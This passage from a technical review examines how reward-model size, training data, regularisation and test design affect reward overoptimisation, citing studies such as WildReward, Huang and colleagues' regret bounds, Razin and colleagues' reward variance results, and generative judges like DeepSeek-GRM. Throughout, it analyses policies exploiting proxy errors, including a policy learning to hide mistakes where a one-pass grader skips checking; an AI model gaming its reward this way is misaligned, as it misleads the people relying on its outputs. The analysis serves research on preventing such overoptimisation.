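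A larger reward model can be better at judging personal taste when it has examples of that taste. In *PersRM-R1* (2025), larger models were consistently more accurate at judging on behalf of a particular person. Those models had one or more examples, while WorldPM had to predict people's choices without any information about them.

### Small proxies that beat larger ones

Better training data can make up for a large difference in size on some tests. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on conversations between people and chatbots rather than on preference pairs. A language model read each user's next message for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as thanks or a complaint about an error, and graded the chatbot's previous reply from 1 to 4. About 82% of follow-up messages in a sample gave no explicit feedback,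 but enough did to produce 186,000 graded replies.

The table compares these proxies with two 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on preference pairs.

| Test | WildReward, 4 billion | WildReward, 8 billion | Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70 billion | INF-ORM, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 82.0% | 83.5% | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 77.0% | 78.4% | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 68.6% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
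| PPE, correct answers | 63.6% | 65.6% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| PPE, human choices | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| RewardBench | 83.6% | 86.0% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| JudgeBench | 61.1% | 66.0% | 65.8% | 70.2% |

The small proxies' clearest advantage is on the hard version of RM-Bench, where length and formatting favour the wrong answer. Between the easy and hard versions, the 70-billion-parameter models lose 38 and 44 points, while the WildReward models lose about 14. A small proxy can therefore learn to rely much less on style than a large one does. Peng and colleagues suggest that the WildReward models learn this from users' complaints about long answers that are wrong.

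None of this shows that small size is an advantage. The 8-billion-parameter WildReward model did better on every test than the 4-billion-parameter one trained on the same data. The 70-billion-parameter models differ in their data, training method and starting language model. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model, whatever data they were trained on. This small effect could matter for the 1-point lead on correct answers, but is unlikely to explain a lead of 16 points or more on the hard version of RM-Bench.

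Small changes to the labels had a larger effect than doubling the model's size. Users sometimes complained when a chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that treated such refusals as bad replies. With the corrections, the 4-billion-parameter proxy preferred the refusal in 90.4% of the test pairs where refusing was right, up from 28.5% without them. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful reply, fell from 97% to 72%.

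The benchmarks also can't show how accurate these proxies would remain under strong optimisation. Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train a policy with online direct preference optimisation. The policy wrote eight responses to each of about 20,000 prompts and learned to favour the one WildReward scored highest over the one it scored lowest. The policy's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when an older 8-billion-parameter proxy scored the responses. They did not test either of the 70-billion-parameter models this way, and they left out reinforcement learning because it was resource-intensive and hard to keep stable, so it is unknown whether a policy would find errors in WildReward sooner than in a larger proxy.

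### Size under reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with WorldPM and report gains of 4% to 8% on Alibaba's internal tests. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the company's own preference data, one starting from WorldPM and one from a model without the forum training, then used each to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. Starting from WorldPM raised the policy's score by 7.9 points on coding, 5.0 on following instructions and 4.6 on creative writing, but by only 2.3 on mathematics and 1.1 on open questions. On the public Arena Hard benchmark the gain was 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues made all these measurements themselves. Both reward models were the same size, so the gains reflect the extra training on forum votes and do not show whether a larger network helps.

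Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA found less benefit from the forum votes when they trained reward models on 82,000 comparisons for *Nemotron-Cascade*. The model that started from WorldPM led at first, but an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size overtook it with longer training, scoring 95.2% on RewardBench against 94.1%. This fits the Alibaba team's finding that forum training generally helped less when more human preference data followed it.

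The NVIDIA team also varied model size while keeping the data and method the same. RewardBench accuracy rose from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion. Style had more influence on the smaller reward models' scores, and policies trained against those models lost more of their own score when the evaluation corrected for style. The larger reward models also handled unfamiliar responses from the policy better during reinforcement learning.

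*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner measure of what size adds under optimisation. Dou, Liu and colleagues trained two conventional reward models in the same way, one with 1.8 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and used PPO to optimise an 8-billion-parameter policy against each. The policy's average score on 20 benchmarks rose by 1.1 points with the smaller reward model and 3.2 points with the larger one.

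Dou and colleagues then trained another 1.8-billion-parameter proxy that also received a good reference answer to each prompt. It raised the policy's average by 3.0 points, almost as much as the conventional proxy with four times as many parameters did. A small proxy apparently needs less knowledge of its own if it has a good answer to compare with, but someone has to supply that answer.

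## Why a low test error does not make a proxy safe to optimise

The accuracy figures for WorldPM and WildReward come from fixed test sets, with no policy being optimised against the proxy. The one-in-a-thousand error that helped explain why the mathematics verifiers failed also shows how much such a test can miss. Suppose gold rewards run from 0 to 1, and a proxy scores every response correctly except one, which has a gold reward of 0 but gets a proxy score of 1. The starting policy writes that response once in every 1,000 samples.

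The proxy's average error is only 0.001, and its static accuracy is about 99.8% because only one random pair in 500 includes the bad response. Yet best-of-1,000 picks the bad response with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

Reinforcement learning can go further and produce a policy that writes the bad response every time. That policy is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the starting policy, about half as far as Stiennon and colleagues' final summarisation policies moved.

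### How error and coverage limit the gold reward

The example is an extreme case of a general result. Let ε² be the proxy's average squared error on responses from the starting policy π₀, and let π be the optimised policy. The proxy's average error on π's responses can be much larger, because π may favour the responses that the proxy gets wrong. How much larger depends on the coverage coefficient,

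C = average, over responses y drawn from π, of π(y)/π₀(y).

If π reproduces only the best 5% of the starting policy's responses, each becomes 20 times as likely as before, so C is 20. If π reproduces only the best 0.1%, C is 1,000. A low C means that the starting policy already covers π's responses.

To find the average error under π, weight each error under π₀ by π(y)/π₀(y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

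average error under π ≤ √(C × ε²).

In the example, ε² is 0.001, and C is 1,000 for a policy that always writes the bad response. The limit is therefore 1, which equals the policy's actual error. For best-of-n, the density n·u^(n−1) given earlier makes C at most n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. When n is 1,000, the limit is 0.71 and the actual average error is 0.63.

A small enough test error therefore guarantees a good policy, but how small it must be depends on how far the policy will move. To keep the average error below 0.1 for every policy with C up to 20, ε² must be at most 0.0005. For C up to 1,000, it must be at most 0.00001.

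In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that a better method of choosing responses cannot avoid this dependence. They measure regret, which is how far a method's average gold reward falls below that of some better policy. For any method, there are a gold reward and a proxy with error ε² for which the regret is at least ¼√(C × ε²), where C now describes the better policy. More computation does not help, because the proxy lacks the information needed to reduce the regret further.

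Best-of-n can do worse than this minimum. With scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out a constant factor, Huang and colleagues show that its regret is at most

C × log(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²).

A larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the better policy's, so the first term shrinks as n grows. It is also more likely to contain one that the proxy overrates, so the second term grows. The n that balances them grows in proportion to ε^(−2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor, so a proxy with a tenth of the error can safely rank only about five times as many samples. Even with the best n, the regret can shrink as slowly as ε^(2/3), so reducing the error a thousandfold might reduce the regret only a hundredfold.

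The second term can reflect real regret. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which regret grows in proportion to √n, up to logarithmic factors, because the proxy makes errors on responses that the starting policy rarely writes. But these are worst cases. A proxy with the same average error could spread its mistakes evenly, or underrate rare responses instead of overrating them, and best-of-n would then do little harm. A team can't tell from the average error which kind of proxy it has.

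Best-of-n also does better if no response is vastly more likely under the better policy than under the starting one. A well-chosen n then brings the regret close to the minimum, but the right n depends on the prompt and on quantities that nobody can measure without the gold reward.

Coverage also helps explain why retraining on a policy's latest outputs works. When the new comparisons come from the current policy, the error is measured on that policy's responses, so C resets to 1. An error that was too rare to show up in the first test set may be common in the second.

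### What regularisation changes

A KL penalty can still allow a rare response to become common. If β is the strength of the penalty and r the proxy's score, the policy that best balances score against KL is proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Huang and colleagues instead penalise the chi-squared divergence, which rises with the square of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) and so makes large ratios expensive. The best policy is then

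π₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability now rises in a straight line with its score, not exponentially.

Suppose that every ordinary response in the example scores 0.5. With the KL penalty, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the bad response's share of the output from 13% to 96%. With the chi-squared penalty, the same change raises it from 0.6% to 1.1%. But an excellent response that the starting policy produces once in 1,000 samples would also get only this small boost, because the method cannot distinguish a rare success from a rare mistake.

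Huang and colleagues used this penalty to build a method for choosing among samples, which they call inference-time pessimism. They prove that, with a suitable β, the method's regret matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor. For any fixed β, the guarantee also holds however large n becomes. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, best-of-n improved and then declined as n grew, while the new method's performance stayed level. A team still has to choose β, and the ideal value depends on C and ε, which the team usually doesn't know. Huang and colleagues also report from earlier work that a KL penalty can fail to achieve the same guarantee, however strong the penalty is.

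Kwa and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about KL penalties under stricter assumptions. They prove that weakening the penalty raises the gold reward without limit if the proxy's error is independent of the gold reward, both have light tails, and the gold reward has no upper bound. This is compatible with the result of Huang and colleagues, who allow errors to fall anywhere. Independence rules out the worked example, where the one large error falls on a worthless response. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice.

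### A correct ranking that teaches slowly

A proxy can also rank every response correctly and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to low reward variance, which is the variance of the proxy's scores over the responses a policy gives to one prompt. Accuracy doesn't measure this variance because it depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning raises the probability of a response according to how far its score exceeds the average.

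Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst. The starting policy writes A half the time and B half the time, and almost never writes C.

| | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy 1 | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0001 |
| Proxy 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

Both proxies use the full range from −1 to 1. But Proxy 1 uses nearly all of it to separate C, which the policy doesn't produce, from A and B, leaving a gap of 0.02 between A and B. Proxy 2 puts B and C in the wrong order but separates A from B by 2. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per response and training follows the exact gradient. The policy then shifts from B to A at a speed proportional to the gap, so the shift takes 100 times as long with Proxy 1, even though Proxy 1 is perfectly accurate.

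Razin and colleagues prove a general version. For a language model trained by this kind of reinforcement learning, the time needed to raise the average gold reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If reward variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum training time is therefore 10 times longer. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly, so the policy cannot leave the flat region quickly. This is only a lower limit on the delay. In the three-response example, it implies that training takes at least about 22 times longer, while the actual factor is 100.

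A second theorem shows that, for policies with one adjustable number per response, a perfectly accurate proxy can take arbitrarily long to produce an improvement that a proxy ranking almost every pair wrongly can produce quickly. It is enough for the inaccurate proxy to score one good response much higher than everything else.

The best proxy also depends on the policy being trained. A different policy might write B and C half the time each and almost never write A. Proxy 1 scores B 1.98 higher than C, so training with it quickly shifts this policy towards B. Training with Proxy 2 shifts it towards C, the worst response. A benchmark that gives each proxy a single score regardless of the policy cannot show this dependence.

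None of this affects best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. With Proxy 1, it selects A whenever A is among the candidates. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate proxy is always optimal for best-of-n, so a proxy can be optimal for that method even when it is nearly useless for the other.

In practice, an algorithm estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, so noise can dominate the estimate when the scores have low variance. Multiplying the scores by a large number raises the variance but also amplifies the noise. When Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments, the pattern of results stayed the same.

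### Seven reward signals for one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a large public reward model, as the gold reward and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five proxies, varying the share of training prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own responses. For the other prompts, they used responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses written by a range of models. They also made a copy of the gold reward that kept every ranking but reduced the distances between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

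| Source of rewards | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

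The flattened gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, this advantage disappeared. The gold reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on a proxy, and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun to exploit the proxy's errors.

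After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward signals, including one designed to be accurate but have low reward variance, so the negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues point out that the relationship varies with the choice of reward models.

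The table also suggests that training a proxy on the policy's own responses can raise variance without rescaling. The more a proxy was trained on these responses, the more its scores for them varied and the more accurately it ranked them. The proxy trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on the UltraFeedback test but the least accurate on the responses it would have to score.

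A second experiment trained several policies with four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. No reward model was best for every policy. One 2-billion-parameter model gave scores with the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match.

### Do undertrained proxies fail by being flat?

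An undertrained proxy may have low reward variance, because a loss close to that of random guessing usually means small gaps between scores. For Gao and colleagues' proxies, the losses correspond to a typical gap of about 0.24 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and about 0.58 after one pass over 8,000. A policy trained on raw scores would learn more slowly from the proxy that saw less data.

This is an inference, not an experimental result. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the comparisons, but not their number or the length of training. Gao and colleagues found that optimising against proxies trained on too few comparisons barely raised the gold reward, but that could happen either because the proxy gives all responses similar scores or because it pushes the policy in nearly random directions.

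Many teams rescale a proxy's scores before reinforcement learning by dividing them by their standard deviation. A proxy that has learned almost nothing would then have scores as widely spread as any other, but much of the spread would reflect arbitrary factors such as its initial weights. The policy would move at normal speed in a poorly chosen direction. Repeated passes over a small dataset can have a similar effect by making the proxy overconfident.

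A flat proxy mostly wastes computation, and a team can see this because the proxy's score hardly rises. A confident but inaccurate proxy is more dangerous because its score rises as expected, and only a separate check against human judgement would reveal the problem.

### How well accuracy predicted results

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set predicts the result of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each with a different share of the training labels reversed. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain in gold reward from optimising against the proxy with the gain from optimising directly against the gold model.

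Accuracy on RewardBench predicted the order of the results moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The ordinary correlations were 0.75 and 0.64, so accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variation in results with best-of-n and 41% with PPO. Policies trained against proxies of similar accuracy often had considerably different results.

Accuracy would predict much more if a proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise. Wen and colleagues worked out the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple form. With best-of-n, a proxy with accuracy a would achieve a fraction

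cos(π(1 − a))

of the gain from a perfect proxy, where π is the number 3.14 and not a policy. The fraction is 71% for an accuracy of 75%, and 95% for an accuracy of 90%. Under these assumptions the gold reward would never fall. But with one of the models as gold, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, while with another it hardly fell at all, even though accuracy was similar. Regressional Goodhart, the effect of this kind of noise, therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

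How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the test responses. For best-of-n, it predicted them best on pairs of a middling and a poor response. For PPO, pairs of a good and a middling response worked better, probably because PPO moves the policy further and so needs a proxy that can tell good responses apart. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five raised the rank correlation for accuracy only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 with best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 with PPO. These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the measurements.

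All the reward models in this experiment had 8 billion parameters and differed only in their training labels, so the results concern proxies trained on noisy data. A small proxy may make different errors. A network that cannot follow a long argument will tend to fail on the same sort of response, while randomly reversed labels don't make any particular mistake more likely.

### Tests that predict overoptimisation

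In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where the correct answer can serve as the gold reward. They ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024, fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law to the gold and proxy scores, and measured the area between the two curves. They then divided that area by the area under the gold curve to get γ, their "degree of overoptimization", which is 0 when the curves coincide.

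The name is slightly misleading, because γ also rises when the proxy merely exaggerates real gains. If a proxy's score always rises twice as fast as the gold reward, γ is 1 even if the gold reward never falls. Still, γ was closely related to how well policies did after best-of-n and PPO, with r² (the share of variation explained) above 0.7 for PPO. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 model runs for each reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that could predict it with fewer runs.

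The study compared 16 test designs, all based on the same 500 problems. The table gives r² between γ and the reward models' accuracy on six of these designs, for two policies. In tests with several solutions, a reward model passes a problem only if it scores every correct solution above every wrong one.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r², mathematics policy | r², general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
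| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without human-feedback training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from the same version of GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o solution in different styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
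| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row is the design RewardBench uses for mathematics, and it predicted almost nothing. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens because people tend to skip steps, while GPT-4o's step-by-step versions averaged 407. A reward model could pass many of these problems by using length or style instead of checking the mathematics.

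Kim and colleagues recommend making the correct and wrong solutions as similar as possible apart from correctness, using several of each, and taking them from many different models. Test sets made by changing only the style of one solution had little variety and predicted γ poorly. A mixture of models probably works better because a policy being optimised also makes many kinds of mistake, and solutions from a single model cover only a few.

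Kim and colleagues advise against choosing a test only because it predicts γ well. One test design had an r² near 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another predicted γ less well but had an r² above 0.83 with PPO results. Counting the share of correct–wrong pairs ranked in the right order generally predicted PPO results better than requiring every pair to be right. They think this is because PPO depends more on a steady signal than on a perfect ranking. With only 14 reward models and 16 designs, some of the leading designs may have done well partly by chance.

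The benefit of the recommendations was less clear outside mathematics. With nine reward models, a test of three good and three bad responses predicted best-of-16 results on programming better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. On safety, its rank correlation with the results was above 0.6, but r² was not statistically significant. RM-Bench correlated strongly and negatively with the safety results, so a team that chose a reward model by its RM-Bench safety score could have ended up with one of the worse options.

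### Does size matter more or less than accuracy suggests?

How much a larger proxy helps depends on the kind of error it removes. If the errors are independent noise, a few points of accuracy matter more than they seem to. By the cosine formula, raising accuracy from 65% to 70% raises the share of the possible gain from 45% to 59%. Stiennon and colleagues' larger proxy was about five points more accurate than their smaller one on some summaries, even when measured against noisy labels.

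If the main danger is a rare response that the proxy badly overrates, a five-point gain in test accuracy is weak evidence that a larger proxy is safer to optimise. The larger proxy could rank thousands more ordinary pairs correctly and still overrate the one response that best-of-1,000 sampling will select. It could also correct that mistake and gain only 0.2 points of accuracy, which most test sets are too small to detect.

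Reducing the number of rare mistakes helps mainly by postponing failure. Suppose a larger proxy overrates one response in 2,000 instead of one in 1,000. With n at 1,000, the chance of picking a bad response falls from 63% to 39%. It returns to 63% when n reaches 2,000, which is only 0.69 nats further from the starting policy. Making the mistakes ten times rarer delays failure by about 2.3 nats. Such a delay matters much more under best-of-n than under reinforcement learning, as with the peaks in Gao and colleagues' laws.

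None of these experiments measures the effect of size directly. Wen and colleagues kept size fixed, and Kim and colleagues lacked the resources to test larger reward models. The four public models that Razin and colleagues compared differed in training as well as size, and the largest, with 8 billion parameters, scored lower on RewardBench than two of the smaller ones. To find out how much a larger proxy helps, a team would have to train proxies of several sizes on the same comparisons, optimise the intended policy against each, and track the gold reward. For generative judges, the amount a judge writes before giving a verdict is another variable, and a more accurate generative judge is also not always more useful.

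## Judges that compute longer before they decide

An ordinary reward model scores a response in a single pass, so it spends no longer on a hard judgement than on an easy one. A person marking a long proof, by contrast, can reread a line, redo a calculation or look for a counterexample before giving a verdict. A bigger network may have more layers, but their number is still fixed. A generative judge can compute for longer by writing out its reasoning, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass through the network.

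### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Nearly all current language models, and the proxies built from them, are transformers. Each layer of a transformer processes every position in the text at the same time, using the results of the layer below. A longer text adds more parallel computation, but it does not allow a longer chain of steps that each depend on the previous one.

To follow a ball under one of five cups, you have to apply a list of swaps in order. Each update is easy, but you need the ball's position after the 49th swap to apply the 50th. The cups and ball are an example of a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and a rule for moving from one to the next.

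*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares transformers with standard classes from complexity theory. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems with AND, OR and NOT gates and majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1. A standard conjecture implies that some finite-state machines lie outside TC⁰. If it is true, no transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately can follow the ball through lists of every length, whatever its weights.

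A transformer can compute more if it writes intermediate steps, and how much more depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the text, n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most, problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every finite-state machine, and some harder problems |
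| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The second row adds little because a computer simulating the transformer needs to store only the tokens written so far and a workspace proportional to log n. This is probably too little memory to tell whether a route exists from one point to another on a map of one-way streets. A transformer that writes about n² tokens can solve that problem.

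For a finite-state machine, the transformer writes the current state after each input. To find the next state, it needs the state it has just written and the matching item in the original text. Finding that item is the difficult part, because the transformer represents positions as fractions with different denominators. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by turning a pair of numbers x and y into the list (x, y, −x, −y) and scaling it to length 1. Scaling removes a shared denominator, so q/i and 1/i give the same list as q and 1. The match between the lists for positions q and k is then

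(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 only when q = k. The transformer can therefore pick out the right item and apply the rule.

These constructions need a slightly modified transformer, and they show only that suitable weights exist, which training may not find. The limits on what a transformer can compute hold however it is trained, but they concern what happens as texts grow longer without bound, so they do not rule out any particular judgement on a text of ordinary length.

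### How far the limit affects real judgements

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit in small transformers. The task was to name an object's final orientation, out of 60 possible ones, after a list of rotations. If the same conjecture holds, a network of fixed depth does no better than guessing once the list is long enough. Networks that wrote down the orientation after each rotation were right every time, even with 128 rotations. Without writing down these steps, a network with 2 layers could follow about 8 rotations, one with 4 layers about 30, and one with 8 layers about 110.

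A single pass limits how much a reward model can compute, but that limit rises quickly with depth. Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter reward model already had 24 layers, so a single pass may be enough for many judgements if the network has learned how to make them.

A model often has not been trained for the task it is given. He and colleagues described the same task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, it was right at most 3% of the time, even with only four rotations. With reasoning, it was right 62% of the time. A two-layer network trained for the task can follow eight rotations, so the larger model probably did not fail for lack of layers. Written reasoning can make up for a lack of training as well as a lack of depth.

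One test replaced the reasoning of four models with meaningless filler and made them answer immediately. Their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models had learned to rely on their reasoning, so the fall does not show how well a network of the same size could do if trained to answer directly.

Judging a solution can also be easier than finding one. He and colleagues point out that if each line follows simply from a few earlier lines, a grader can check all the lines in parallel and combine the results in a single pass. If the solution skips a long calculation, the grader has to redo it, and if it gives only the final answer, the grader may have to solve the whole problem. A policy optimised against a one-pass grader could therefore learn to put its errors where it skips steps.

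In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) found that a judge can work well in a single pass when it grades fully written solutions. Their judge has 26 billion parameters and outputs the probability that a solution's final answer is correct, without writing an analysis or seeing the reference answer. They used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% they got by training on the answer key. Random rewards raised accuracy by less than a point.

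The judge was less reliable on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge gave solutions an average 28% chance of being correct, though only 17% were. The policy still gained 1.9 points on MATH-500. Training on the answer key gave a slightly larger gain, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both researchers work for the company that built the judge, and training lasted only 100 steps. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, so the result provides little evidence about small one-pass proxies.

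Many judgements have no known sequence of steps. No theorem gives the number of steps needed to decide which of two stories is better, so only experiments can show whether written reasoning helps.

### Adding up many critiques

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University increased a judge's computation by having it write many critiques of the same responses. They trained a 27-billion-parameter judge called DeepSeek-GRM. For each prompt, it writes principles for assessing the responses, then a critique based on those principles, then a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each response.

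In the first stage of training, the researchers collected critiques of responses whose correct ranking they knew, and discarded critiques that led to the wrong choice. They also removed examples that the model always got right. In the second stage, they trained the judge with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 if it gave the best response the highest score and −1 if it did not.

To judge a set of responses, DeepSeek-GRM writes up to 32 independent critiques and adds up the scores each response receives. The responses appear in a different order each time, which reduces bias towards the first or last. Different critiques can also use different principles. The total is finer than a single score because, with 32 critiques, it can take any whole value from 32 to 320. A second network, called a meta reward model, estimates whether each critique reached the right verdict, and only the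 half it rates highest count towards the total.

The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with a one-pass proxy that the team built from the same model with compatible training data. It also includes a 340-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA. RMB is another collection of preference tests.

| Proxy | RewardBench | PPE, human choices | PPE, correct answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass proxy, 27 billion | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
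| DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 70.5 |

Most of the benefit came from the first few critiques. The average score was 67.9 with one randomly sampled critique, 70.6 with eight combined, and 71.0 with 32. The single critique in the table scored higher because the judge chose the most probable token at each step instead of sampling. Combining critiques cancels random variation, but a mistake that appears in most of them remains. Adding the meta reward model helped more than going from 8 to 32 critiques, presumably because it can reject a common mistake.

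The DeepSeek team also trained larger judges with the same method. On RewardBench, 32 critiques from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as one from a 671-billion-parameter judge. Using the smaller judge this way takes less memory but more computation, since running 27 billion parameters 32 times is equivalent to running 864 billion once for each token. The difference in computation is even greater in practice because the larger judge uses only some of its parameters for each token.

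Written critiques did not improve every kind of judgement. The one-pass proxy was better than every version of DeepSeek-GRM at identifying correct answers, where careful checking should matter most. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek suggest that one-pass proxies learn hidden signs of a correct solution, while a generative judge needs stronger reasoning to check one thoroughly. Writing more also helps only if the text contains useful checks. On a sample of 300 RewardBench items, DeepSeek-R1, which writes very long chains of reasoning, did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge trained to write critiques.

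All these results come from fixed test sets. The DeepSeek team left the use of its judge in reinforcement learning to future work and named the computation needed to generate critiques as an obstacle.

### Judges that train policies to write stories

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used generative judges to train policies in creative writing. The judges had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the policies had 0.6, 1.7, 4 or 8 billion. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, and others gave only their choice.

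The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, each pair written for the same prompt. It learned to choose the story with more votes, and did so for 79% of the pairs in a separate test. It then labelled about 21,800 pairs to train the smaller judges. All the judges and policies were Qwen3 models.

The direct-answer judges learned by supervised training, which raises the probability of the correct choice. The reasoning judges learned by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same prompt. An attempt earned a reward if its final choice was correct, regardless of its reasoning. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, GRPO raised agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. Training the judge to imitate the reasoning of an untuned 32-billion-parameter model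 raised agreement only to 64.7%.

Raychev and colleagues also gave a bonus for choosing correctly in both orders of the same two stories, but it had almost no effect. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct attempt in a group. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels a factor that all the rewards share.

At every size, reasoning judges had higher static accuracy than direct-answer judges. The researchers then used both kinds to train policies by online direct preference optimisation. At each step, a policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. A judge compared each pair in both orders, and the policy learned to favour the winner. The researchers discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. Most runs lasted about 460 steps, and the gold judge compared stories from snapshots of the policies taken every ten steps.

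The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these comparisons into Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means winning ten times out of eleven. The table shows the Elo lead of the best snapshot trained with a direct-answer judge over the best one trained with a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy | Judge | Lead, Elo points | 95% interval | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
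| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
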